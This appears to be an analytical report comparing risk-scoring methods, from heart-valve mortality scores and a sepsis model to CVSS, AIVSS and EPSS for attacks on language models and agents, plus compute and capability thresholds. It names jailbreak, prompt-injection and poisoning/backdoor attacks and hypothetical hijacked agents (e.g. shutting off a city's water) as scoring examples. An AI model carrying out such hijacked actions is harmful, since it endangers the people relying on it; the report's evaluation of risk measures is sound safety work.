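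Iacovelli, Loizzi and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Mortality Risk Scores in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation*, tested the same three scores on a different outcome in 1,763 patients at five Italian centres. The outcome was "early safety", which means avoiding death, stroke, serious bleeding and several other complications for 30 days. Under one standard definition, 14.1% of patients failed to achieve it, and the scores had c-statistics from 0.58 to 0.60. Under a newer definition, which also counts complications such as the need for a permanent pacemaker, 40.4% of the same patients failed, and the c-statistics fell to between 0.51 and 0.52. The scores were designed to predict death, and the study did not compare predicted with observed deaths at 30 days, so it provides little evidence of how well they do that. But it does show how much a measured rate of harm can depend on the definition.

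Recent reviews have found that the surgical scores rank TAVI patients poorly. Klausa, Świątoniowska-Lonc and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Utility and Limitations of Traditional Risk Scores*, report c-statistics of at most 0.70 for EuroSCORE II and the STS score at 30 days. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Early predictive value of prediction models for mortality*, reviewed 36 studies and found pooled values of 0.616 and 0.640. By comparison, *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery* cites a pooled value of 0.79 for EuroSCORE II in heart surgery. The values for TAVI may be lower partly because the patients are more alike, since doctors had already selected them for high surgical risk.

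The reviews and validation studies differ on which patients the scores misjudge. Klausa and colleagues conclude that the scores underestimate risk in frail and high-risk patients, but Wolff and colleagues found that the scores overestimated deaths most in high-risk patients. One reason may be that Klausa and colleagues also consider kidney damage, neurological complications and long hospital stays, which mortality scores do not predict.

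### Updating the old score

EuroSCORE II is an update of a generic index. Its developers reassessed the old indicators and re-estimated their weights on newer operations, which generally improved the predictions for surgery. Among all 7,161 surgical patients in the study that included octogenarians, the ratio of observed to expected deaths went from 0.77 with the old score to 1.10 with the new one. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* reports a larger change at a Dutch centre, from 0.22 with the logistic version to 1.50. However, that study divided the death rate by the median prediction. A few very ill patients usually pull the mean above the median, so the new score probably underestimated deaths by less than 1.50 implies.

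For TAVI, the update removed much of the error in average predicted mortality. The overestimate fell from a factor of four to 1.5 in Britain, and from six to two in Germany. In Brazil, however, the new score predicted too few deaths. The ranking of patients by risk hardly improved, with the c-statistic rising by 0.02 in both Britain and Germany. One would expect these results if the newer surgical data reflected lower mortality but contained little information about which patients are at risk from a catheter procedure.

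The update also made the old cut-off unusable. In Aachen, 65 of the 206 surgical and TAVI patients had a logistic EuroSCORE above 20%, and eight of them died. Very few patients scored above 10% on EuroSCORE II, so the old cut-off would have selected almost nobody. Goetzenich and colleagues found that a cut-off of 2.8% would have identified 77 patients, including all nine who died, but they warn that the sample is too small to establish a valid cut-off. The two scores also ranked the TAVI patients quite differently, so no new cut-off would have reproduced the old selection.

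### Scores built for TAVI

Silva and colleagues concluded that TAVI needed its own scores, and several research groups built them from national registries. Wolff and colleagues tested three of these on their German patients, and Martin and colleagues tested two of the three in Britain:

| Score | Data used to build it | c-statistic in its own validation | Germany (3.7% died) | UK (5.4% died) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
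| FRANCE-2 | French TAVI patients, 2010–2011 | 0.59 | 9.2%; 0.66 | 9.2%; 0.62 |
| OBSERVANT | Italian TAVI patients, 2010–2012 | 0.71 | 5.8%; 0.60 | 7.1%; 0.57 |
| GAVS-II | German patients, 2011–2012, 45% TAVI and 55% surgery | 0.74 | 9.4%; 0.63 | not tested |

None of them ranked the German patients significantly better than the surgical scores did. All six scores in the study overestimated mortality, and the study concluded that risk modelling for TAVI "remains unsolved". Even GAVS-II, which was built from German data, did no better than the others on the German patients.

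In Britain, the American College of Cardiology (ACC) score did best, with a c-statistic of 0.64 and a predicted mortality of 5.2%. Martin and colleagues caution that its developers designed it mainly to predict deaths in hospital. Its average prediction may therefore match deaths at 30 days partly by coincidence. It also exaggerated the differences between patients (slope 0.67), though less than EuroSCORE II did (slope 0.40). FRANCE-2 had a slope of 0.69. The bespoke scores therefore had real but small advantages.

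Klausa and colleagues are more favourable, writing that newer TAVI scores generally rank patients better than the surgical ones. Wang and colleagues' pooled results give little support for this at 30 days. The values were 0.575 for FRANCE-2, 0.597 for OBSERVANT and 0.630 for the ACC score, all below the 0.640 for the surgical STS score.

Bespoke scores with similar c-statistics may still classify different patients as high-risk. For each score, Martin and colleagues divided the British patients into three risk groups of roughly equal size. Of the 1,951 patients in the highest group under FRANCE-2, only 31.8% were also in the highest group under both OBSERVANT and the ACC score.

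The scores performed disappointingly partly because they quickly became outdated. From 2010 to 2012, when researchers were collecting much of the data for these scores, about 6.5% of TAVI patients in the German hospitals died within 30 days. FRANCE-2 was well calibrated on its original French data, according to *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, but it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred in the German study.

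A useful indicator can also become less useful as medical practice changes. In Germany, 7.5% of patients died after doctors inserted the catheter through the tip of the heart, compared with 3.2% after insertion through the groin. FRANCE-2 predicted too many deaths in both groups, but its predicted risk for the first group was about twice that for the second, close to the actual ratio. EuroSCORE II predicted only a slight difference. By 2018, doctors went through the groin in 95.5% of cases, so the insertion route could distinguish few patients from the rest.

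The small number of deaths also limited the scores. Researchers had only 114 deaths to build and test OBSERVANT. Frailty might add useful information, and Klausa and colleagues report that it independently predicted death in a later British score. But many registries do not record it consistently, and Wolff and colleagues note that it is hard to classify.

Machine-learning models have better reported results than the older scores. Wang and colleagues give them a pooled c-statistic of 0.699 at 30 days. However, many of the studies tested their models on patients from the same dataset used for training, and many had too few cases or handled missing data poorly. A fair comparison would require tests on patients from other datasets.

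### The Epic Sepsis Model

Even a score built for its purpose can perform much worse in independent tests than in its developer's own. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own studies at three sites found an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled independent tests covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. The results varied greatly between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external values from 0.47 to 0.83.

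Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons for the gap. One is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as an indicator. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score may partly repeat their diagnosis. Another is that its developers had compared its predictions with a definition of sepsis not based on clinical criteria.

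Epic released a redesigned version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Sepsis occurred in 7,401 of those visits, far more than the number of deaths in most TAVI studies. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits. This time the independent results broadly confirmed Epic's own figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86. Redesigning a bespoke score can therefore work when developers correct specific faults and have many outcomes to learn from.

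Even with better ranking, no single cut-off worked everywhere. To detect 60% of the sepsis cases in the test, one health system needed a cut-off of 14 on the model's 100-point scale and another needed 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at these cut-offs did not have sepsis. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would reduce the share detected there from 60% to about 42%.

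### Limits of the analogy

The TAVI studies had much better outcome data than researchers have for grave AI harms. Between 3.7% and 9.1% of patients died within 30 days, so the British study had 360 deaths to analyze. Researchers knew within a month whether a patient had died, and they rarely had to argue about it. The British team used national death records, and the Brazilian team completed follow-up for 416 of its 418 patients. The gravest harms from AI are much rarer and may take longer to appear, and investigators may disagree about whether an AI system caused them. Counting these harms may be more like measuring early safety, where a new definition nearly tripled the number of failures.

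Patients also can't optimise for a score the way developers can, since they can't lower their age to get below a cut-off. Doctors do respond to scores, and in Aachen the score influenced which operation a patient had, but the patients were not trying to improve their scores.

Researchers can usually infer little from one patient's death about whether the next patient will die, but copies of the same AI model share the same flaws, so a failure in one can be evidence that others will fail too. Developers also replace models far more often than hospitals adopt a new kind of valve, so researchers have less time to collect outcome data before it is out of date.

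Other differences make AI easier to assess. TAVI patients were mostly elderly people with the same disease, so ranking them by risk would have been hard even with a good score. AI systems range from spam filters to agents that can transfer money, and a crude index may be enough to separate them. Developers can also run a system thousands of times before release and change one feature at a time, whereas a patient usually has the operation only once.

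## Scoring exercises in security: software severity scores applied to language models and agents

Security researchers have also applied old scores to new cases, but usually without the outcome data that made the heart-valve studies informative. In a typical exercise, they score a set of attacks or flaws and judge whether the results look sensible. This can reveal an indicator that never varies or a formula that gives odd results, but not whether higher scores correspond to more harm.

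### What CVSS measures

An assessor using CVSS 4.0, the newest version, answers eleven questions about a software flaw. Five concern how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether they need an account first. The other six concern damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the flawed system and in other systems connected to it. According to OWASP, an organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, experts sorted the possible combinations of answers into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score. A flaw receives its group's score, minus a small amount if it is milder than the worst flaw in the group.

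The CVSS base score measures a flaw's severity, not the chance of an attack, and it depends little on what the flawed system controls. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker with privileged access to the local network feeds false data to an AI agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the water supply. The base score is 6.9, or medium, partly because the attacker needs that access. CVSS has optional metrics for the importance of the affected system and for whether a working exploit exists.

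*SkillVetBench* reports a similar gap for agent skills. Data-exposure problems scored 1.84 on CVSS and supply-chain problems scored 2.30, both low, but the benchmark's own agent-specific assessment labelled both "suspicious". The paper argues that the danger lies in what the instructions lead an agent to do, which CVSS doesn't describe. This is plausible, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which assessment is right.

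### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested CVSS and three other scoring systems on attacks against language models. They collected 56 published attacks, eight from each of seven types. Two types were jailbreaks, which make a model break its rules, either with access to its internals (white-box) or without (black-box). The other five were prompt injection (hijacked instructions), evasion (misleading inputs), extraction (copying a model), inference (identifying its training data) and poisoning (corrupting the model, including with hidden backdoors).

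The other systems work differently from CVSS. DREAD, an older method from Microsoft, averages five ratings out of 10, for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In this study, the OWASP Risk Rating combines 15 ratings, including the attacker's motivation and the damage to a company's reputation. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of combining ratings. The assessor answers questions such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw, and the answers lead to a recommendation, from "defer" to "immediate".

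Mansour Bahar and Wazan estimated that scoring everything by hand could take months or years, so they used three AI systems as raters (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI), averaged their ratings and reviewed their reasoning. They checked this method against official assessments of nine known software flaws. The CVSS answers matched completely for seven flaws, but the SSVC answers did so for only one. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments, such as attackers losing interest in a flaw. That could explain two of the SSVC mismatches, but most of the others concerned the flaw's impact or its usefulness to an attacker. The CVSS matches may also partly reflect memorization, because the official scores had been public for years.

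The study then measured how much each rating varied within a type of attack. For numerical ratings, it used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The damage ratings for white-box jailbreaks had a mean of 7.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.70, so their coefficient was 9.4%. For answers in categories, it used entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of attacks that get each answer. Entropy is 0 if all attacks get the same answer and 1 if they split evenly between two answers.

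DREAD ratings varied little. Almost all damage ratings were 7, 8 or 9, and their coefficient of variation was below 10% for five of the seven attack types. Discoverability was usually rated 5 or 6. Reproducibility ratings varied more, with a coefficient of 18% for white-box jailbreaks. The paper reports 21% for prompt injection, but the eight ratings it lists give about 15%.

Under CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks were scored as reaching the system over a network. Most also needed no special privileges and no action by another user. Within each type of attack, the scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability often didn't vary, because attacks of that type tended to affect the same one or two in the same way. Only attack complexity varied enough to be useful.

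**The OWASP Risk Rating** had a wider scale and therefore somewhat more variation than CVSS, but many of its coefficients were still below 10%.

SSVC barely distinguished between the attacks. Fifty-three of the 56 had a published demonstration, and most were easy to automate. Its decision tree assigned immediate action to 26 of the 32 jailbreak, prompt-injection and poisoning attacks.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that all four systems are inadequate for attacks on language models because their ratings vary too little to distinguish one attack from another.

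### What a narrow spread shows

An indicator with the same value in every case can't help to rank them, so the study does identify parts of CVSS that are useless for this set of attacks. But security teams act on the final score, which can vary even when most of its inputs don't. The final results for three of the types were:

| System | Black-box jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
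| CVSS | 5.4–8.2: 3 medium, 5 high | 5.9–9.3: 5 medium, 2 high, 1 critical | 5.3–9.3: 3 medium, 4 high, 1 critical |
| OWASP Risk Rating | 3.0–3.8: 8 high | 1.9–4.4: 2 medium, 4 high, 2 critical | 3.7–4.9: 1 high, 7 critical |
| SSVC | 6 immediate, 2 scheduled | 7 immediate, 1 defer | 7 immediate, 1 scheduled |

The prompt-injection attacks received three different grades under CVSS, and poisoning clearly rated worse than black-box jailbreaks under the OWASP Risk Rating. The claim that the systems can't distinguish between attacks is therefore much more accurate for SSVC than for the other two.

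The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it also makes severe attacks look more alike than mild ones. In the OWASP Risk Rating, the availability ratings for white-box jailbreaks had a standard deviation of 1.1 and a mean of 2.0, giving a coefficient of 56%. DREAD's reproducibility ratings for the same attacks had a larger standard deviation, 1.3, but a mean of 7.5, so their coefficient was 18%.

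The choice of attacks may explain some of the uniformity. Researchers usually demonstrate the attacks they publish, so it is unsurprising that 53 of the 56 had a demonstration. If the attacks are similar in severity, similar scores are correct. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary software flaws, where clustering is a problem too. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. Many flaws fell into the same few grades, and the systems agreed very little about which ones ranked first.

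The raters affected the spread of scores as well. Averaging three raters tends to pull scores towards the middle. But when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, the researchers asked it for distinct evaluations and it changed three ratings, so some of the differences may exist only because the researchers asked for them. Perplexity AI also rated the effect of the same attacks on confidentiality differently in separate conversations.

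More fundamentally, the study didn't measure any harm. The spread of the scores doesn't show whether they are valid, because random scores would be widely spread and valid ones could be close together. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding more answer options, but that would increase the spread even if the assessors were guessing. Their suggestion to include an attack's success rate is more promising, because researchers can measure it, although it varies with the model and the number of attempts.

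Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS scores with whether a flaw later appeared on a US government list of flaws that attackers have exploited. The listed flaws tended to have higher scores, which suggests that CVSS has some value for ranking ordinary flaws. A similar test for language models would require records of which attacks criminals went on to use and how much damage those attacks did.

### AIVSS: a supplement for agents

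OWASP has built the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to supplement CVSS for AI agents. The latest version appears to be 0.8, which Huang (2026) dates to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS is based on the premise that an agent can make an ordinary flaw more dangerous. For example, a flaw that exposes a database is serious in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database and email its contents to a competitor.

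The calculation has four steps:

1. The assessor finds the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score, C.
2. The assessor rates ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). They are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The ratings add up to F, the factor sum.
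3. The uplift is (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T. T is the threat multiplier, which is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical.
4. The final score is (C + uplift) × M. M is the mitigation factor, which is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose C is 6.0, F is 7 and T is 0.97. The uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.7, so the score without safeguards is 8.7, or high. With strong safeguards, it is 8.7 × 0.67 = 5.8, or medium. The agent's score is now lower than the 6.0 CVSS score of the flaw inside it, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor".

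### How the formula behaves

Rearranging the formula makes its effect clearer. If k stands for (F / 10) × T, the score before mitigation is:

C + (10 − C) × k = 10k + (1 − k) × C

For the agent in the example, k is 0.679, so the score is 6.79 + 0.321 × C, where C is the CVSS score. Any flaw with a CVSS score of at least 0.5 is therefore rated high, or critical if its CVSS score is at least 6.8. Flaws in the same agent keep their CVSS order if the threat multiplier stays the same. The calculation resembles adjusting the intercept and slope of an old index, except that OWASP did not fit the numbers to outcomes.

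In OWASP's ten worked scenarios, the AIVSS scores are closer together than the CVSS scores. The CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three critical, while the AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven critical. The coefficient of variation falls from 31% to 9%, so by the standard that Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied to CVSS, the score made for agents separates these cases less well. This may not matter if all ten risks really are severe, and OWASP did choose them as core risks. AIVSS also ranks the scenarios in nearly the same order as CVSS, although OWASP writes that its method can significantly reorder findings. AIVSS only breaks one tie and reverses one pair, cascading failures and identity impersonation.

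The formula gives agents the most similar scores when the underlying flaw is most severe. If the flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4, an agent with none of the ten features scores 9.4 and an agent with all of them scores 10.0. If the flaw has a score of 2.1, the features can add up to 7.9 points. One could defend this because both agents with the 9.4 flaw need urgent repair. But a team with many critical flaws and little time would get little help from the score in deciding whether to fix a chatbot or an agent with access to a power station first.

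The formula weights all factors equally, so an agent with full ratings for autonomy, tools and self-modification has the same factor sum as one with full ratings for natural-language control, opacity and memory, although the first can probably do more damage. OWASP lists the features that matter most for each kind of risk, such as autonomy, tools and language for tool misuse, but the formula doesn't use this list. Equal weights are still a reasonable starting point, since nobody has recorded enough harms to estimate better ones.

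Some AIVSS features also overlap with CVSS. CVSS version 4.0 already scores damage to connected systems, and AIVSS adds points for interaction with other agents. OWASP's scenario of cascading failures gets the highest CVSS ratings for integrity and availability in connected systems, then a full point for interaction with other agents. The assessor may therefore count the same danger twice.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank findings, but the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10, so OWASP advises against averaging scores across findings. Yet the formula adds and multiplies ratings that are also ordinal. For example, partial autonomy and partial access to tools together count as much as full autonomy alone. Small judgements can also change the grade, since raising one feature from partial to full adds about 0.2 points in the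 worked example and 0.4 for a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1.

The mitigation factor has the largest effect. OWASP sets its minimum at 0.67 because no safeguard can fully remove the risk that agents add. That reason concerns only the uplift, but the factor multiplies the whole score. With strong safeguards, even a score of 10 becomes 6.7, so no flaw can be rated high or critical, whatever the agent controls. In the worked example, applying the factor only to the uplift would give 6.0 + 2.7 × 0.67 = 7.8. Good safeguards can also make the original flaw harder to exploit, which is an argument for reducing the whole score, but OWASP does not make it.

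OWASP replies that the minimum is a provisional value that its designers agreed on. It invites comments and plans to calibrate the value as organisations report how well safeguards work in practice. This is fair for a new standard, but OWASP already recommends using the scores, alongside judgement, to classify agents before deployment and decide how thoroughly to review them. An arbitrary constant can therefore affect which agents are reviewed more closely.

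### The same flaw under two versions

An earlier version of AIVSS used a different formula, T × (C + F) / 2, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum. Seven of OWASP's scenarios have the same CVSS score in both versions:

| Scenario | CVSS | Factor sum: earlier, v0.8 | Earlier score | v0.8 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 8.5, 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 7.0, 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
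| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 7.5, 8.0 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 5.5, 7.5 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 6.0, 7.5 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 5.0, 7.5 | 5.8 | 9.2 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0, 6.5 | 5.0 | 9.7 |

The old formula could score a flaw lower in an agent than in ordinary software. The new one can do so only if the agent has safeguards. But it raises scores so much that six of the seven scenarios are now critical, when none was before.

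The ratings changed as well as the formula. For the supply-chain scenario, OWASP's experts raised the agent's factor sum from 1.0 to 6.5 out of 10. They changed their ratings of unpredictability, opacity, identity and interaction with other agents from absent to full. Such a large revision suggests that two competent assessors could also disagree widely about one agent. In this scenario, the new formula affected the final score more than the new ratings did, since it would have given 9.4 even with the old factor sum.

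Both versions are in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an August security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses version 0.5, which also averages the CVSS score and the factor sum. In one design of the payment system, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 gets an AIVSS score of 6.3 (medium), which implies a factor sum of about 4. With the same factor sum, the version 0.8 formula would give 9.3 (critical). An AIVSS score therefore means little unless the assessor also reports the version.

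### EPSS: a score fitted to attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also manages, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within the next 30 days. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025), its inputs include the flaw's description, its age and reports of current threats. FIRST updates the scores daily and regularly retrains the model as attackers change their behaviour.

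Because EPSS predicts an observable event, researchers can test it. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) used the information available on 1 December 2022 to score published flaws, then checked which ones attackers exploited over the following 30 days. For each scoring system, it chose the cut-off that best balanced two aims, selecting few harmless flaws and missing few exploited ones:

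| System | Flaws selected | Selected flaws that attackers exploited | Exploited flaws that the cut-off selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3 | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS 1 | 2.9% | 43.0% | 31.1% |
| EPSS 2 | 4.0% | 45.5% | 44.8% |
| EPSS 3 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

The first version of EPSS found almost as large a share of the exploited flaws as CVSS did, while selecting about a fifth as many flaws. The third version found more than twice as large a share as CVSS. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper that introduced the first version, reported a similar advantage. A team that repaired every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 9 would have had to repair 813 flaws to catch a quarter of the exploited ones, compared with 181 using EPSS. These results are a fair test of using CVSS alone to decide what to repair first, but not of its validity as a measure of severity,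 because it was not designed to predict exploitation.

EPSS improved between versions partly because it used more data. *SecScore* (2024) notes that it grew from 16 variables in its first version to 1,477 in its third. The paper also reports concerns about the quality of the data, how well people can interpret the model, and whether it adapts to new trends. Koscinski and colleagues add that FIRST does not publish the underlying data or code, which makes independent scrutiny harder.

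Their own test of EPSS was much less favourable. Fewer than 20% of the Microsoft flaws that reached the government's list of exploited flaws had ever had a predicted probability above 50% before they were listed. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS fails to predict exploitation with high confidence. A team that acted only above 50% would have missed most of these flaws, but this result alone doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong. If 1,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, a perfectly calibrated score will give each of them 5%, and about 50 will still be exploited.

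EPSS in its current form would not solve the problem for agents. It covers flaws listed in a public catalogue, but an attacker may hijack an agent's instructions without using any of them. It also estimates the chance of exploitation but not the damage, so an organisation would still need a measure of severity.

The EPSS method could carry over to agents if researchers had enough data on outcomes. Security companies continually observe attacks on ordinary software, which gives EPSS new data to fit. An equivalent for agents would need records of the agents in use, their features and safeguards, and the attempted attacks on them, including which ones succeeded. Reports of successful attacks alone wouldn't be enough, because they omit the agents that nobody attacked and the attacks that safeguards stopped. With the fuller records, OWASP could estimate how much an agent's autonomy or a strong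 safeguard changes the odds of harm, instead of assigning every feature the same weight and every strong safeguard a factor of 0.67.

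## Correlational studies: training compute and general capability as measures of risk

FIRST fits a score to records of attacks on software, but nobody has enough records of AI harms to do the same. Regulators and researchers instead use quantities they can already measure and expect to rise with risk, mainly training compute and general capability. The evidence for both comes from correlational studies, which compare many models to check whether those trained with more compute do better on tests, and whether those that do better also know more about dangerous subjects. These studies can show that a proxy ranks models sensibly by what they can do. But they include no data on harmful events, so they can't show how likely harm is at a given level of compute or capability.

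### Why laws start with training compute

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, the training run would need about 5,300 chips for ten weeks.

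The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. This threshold was unchanged as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

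Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is the best available first filter for risk. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while capability tests and user counts come later. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that developers are expected under the AI Act to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because they have to allocate computing resources before a large training run. An outside party, such as the company that rents out the chips, can check the figure without learning how the model works. More compute also costs more, so a threshold spares most small developers.

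Compute is fairly hard to disguise, too, because a developer who cuts it usually gets a weaker model. One way around this is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a small one with little compute. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines tell developers to count the compute behind the large model as well.

These arguments support a limited use of compute. Heim and Koessler call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it to decide which models to examine, but generally not which safeguards to require. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) says that laws use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

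Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Mistaken inclusions are more likely to be corrected than mistaken omissions, because a developer has a strong incentive to contest a designation that brings extra duties, while a dangerous model below the threshold may go unnoticed until someone examines it.

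### How the threshold drifts

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵ / gᵗ after t years:

| Years later | Efficiency improves 3× a year | Efficiency improves 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
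| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

To cover the same capability after three years, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by 27 at the slower rate or by 216 at the faster one. Uncertainty about the rate alone therefore makes the right threshold uncertain by a factor of eight.

According to an explanatory recital in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the threshold should change with algorithms and hardware, but it is not obvious whether it should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler point out that regulators should raise it if models just above it turn out to pose little risk, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers. They also report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer's largest run would grow 64-fold in three years. A fixed threshold could then cover many models that no longer cause concern and miss efficient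 new ones as capable as those it was meant to catch.

Lowering the threshold would solve the problem if every developer became more efficient at the same rate, much as shifting the intercept corrects a score after the base rate changes. It works less well when some developers are far more efficient than others, or when capability comes from sources that the compute count leaves out.

Training after the main run is one such source, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the resulting improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They nevertheless recommended leaving the compute for this later training out of the count, partly because fine-tuning usually used only about 1% as much as the main run. The AI Act's recital includes it, which looks like the better approach now that developers rely heavily on later training to improve reasoning. Bengio, Clare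 and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models now receive such training. During 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25%, largely without bigger training runs. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable OpenAI model, in which case compute ranks the two models in the wrong order.

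Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses at run time. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly 100 times as much computation as one that writes 1,000, and it may solve much harder problems. The same trained model can do either, and its training compute is the same in both cases.

### What capability scores combine

Regulators could avoid some of this drift by measuring capability directly. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, but consider it much harder to measure.

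The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' results on dozens of benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, in areas such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. In simplified form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates these together from a large table of results. A model doesn't need a result on every benchmark, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they share few benchmarks.

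Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a ten-point rise doesn't correspond to any particular increase in danger. A single number also doesn't show unusual strengths. For example, a model with ordinary general ability but exceptional knowledge of viruses would have an unremarkable score.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has its own version of the index. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used it in a study of the company in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This evidence comes from only one company, but it suggests that the relation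 between compute and capability can change within a year.

### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's own measure of capability has a more intuitive unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the length of the rest. Each model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

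p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to the fit for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The model would then have a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task. Its 80% horizon would be h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours, so requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would shorten the horizon by a factor of about ten.

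The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work alone. It also doesn't imply an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. The length of a particular cyberattack alone is therefore fairly weak evidence of whether a model can carry it out.

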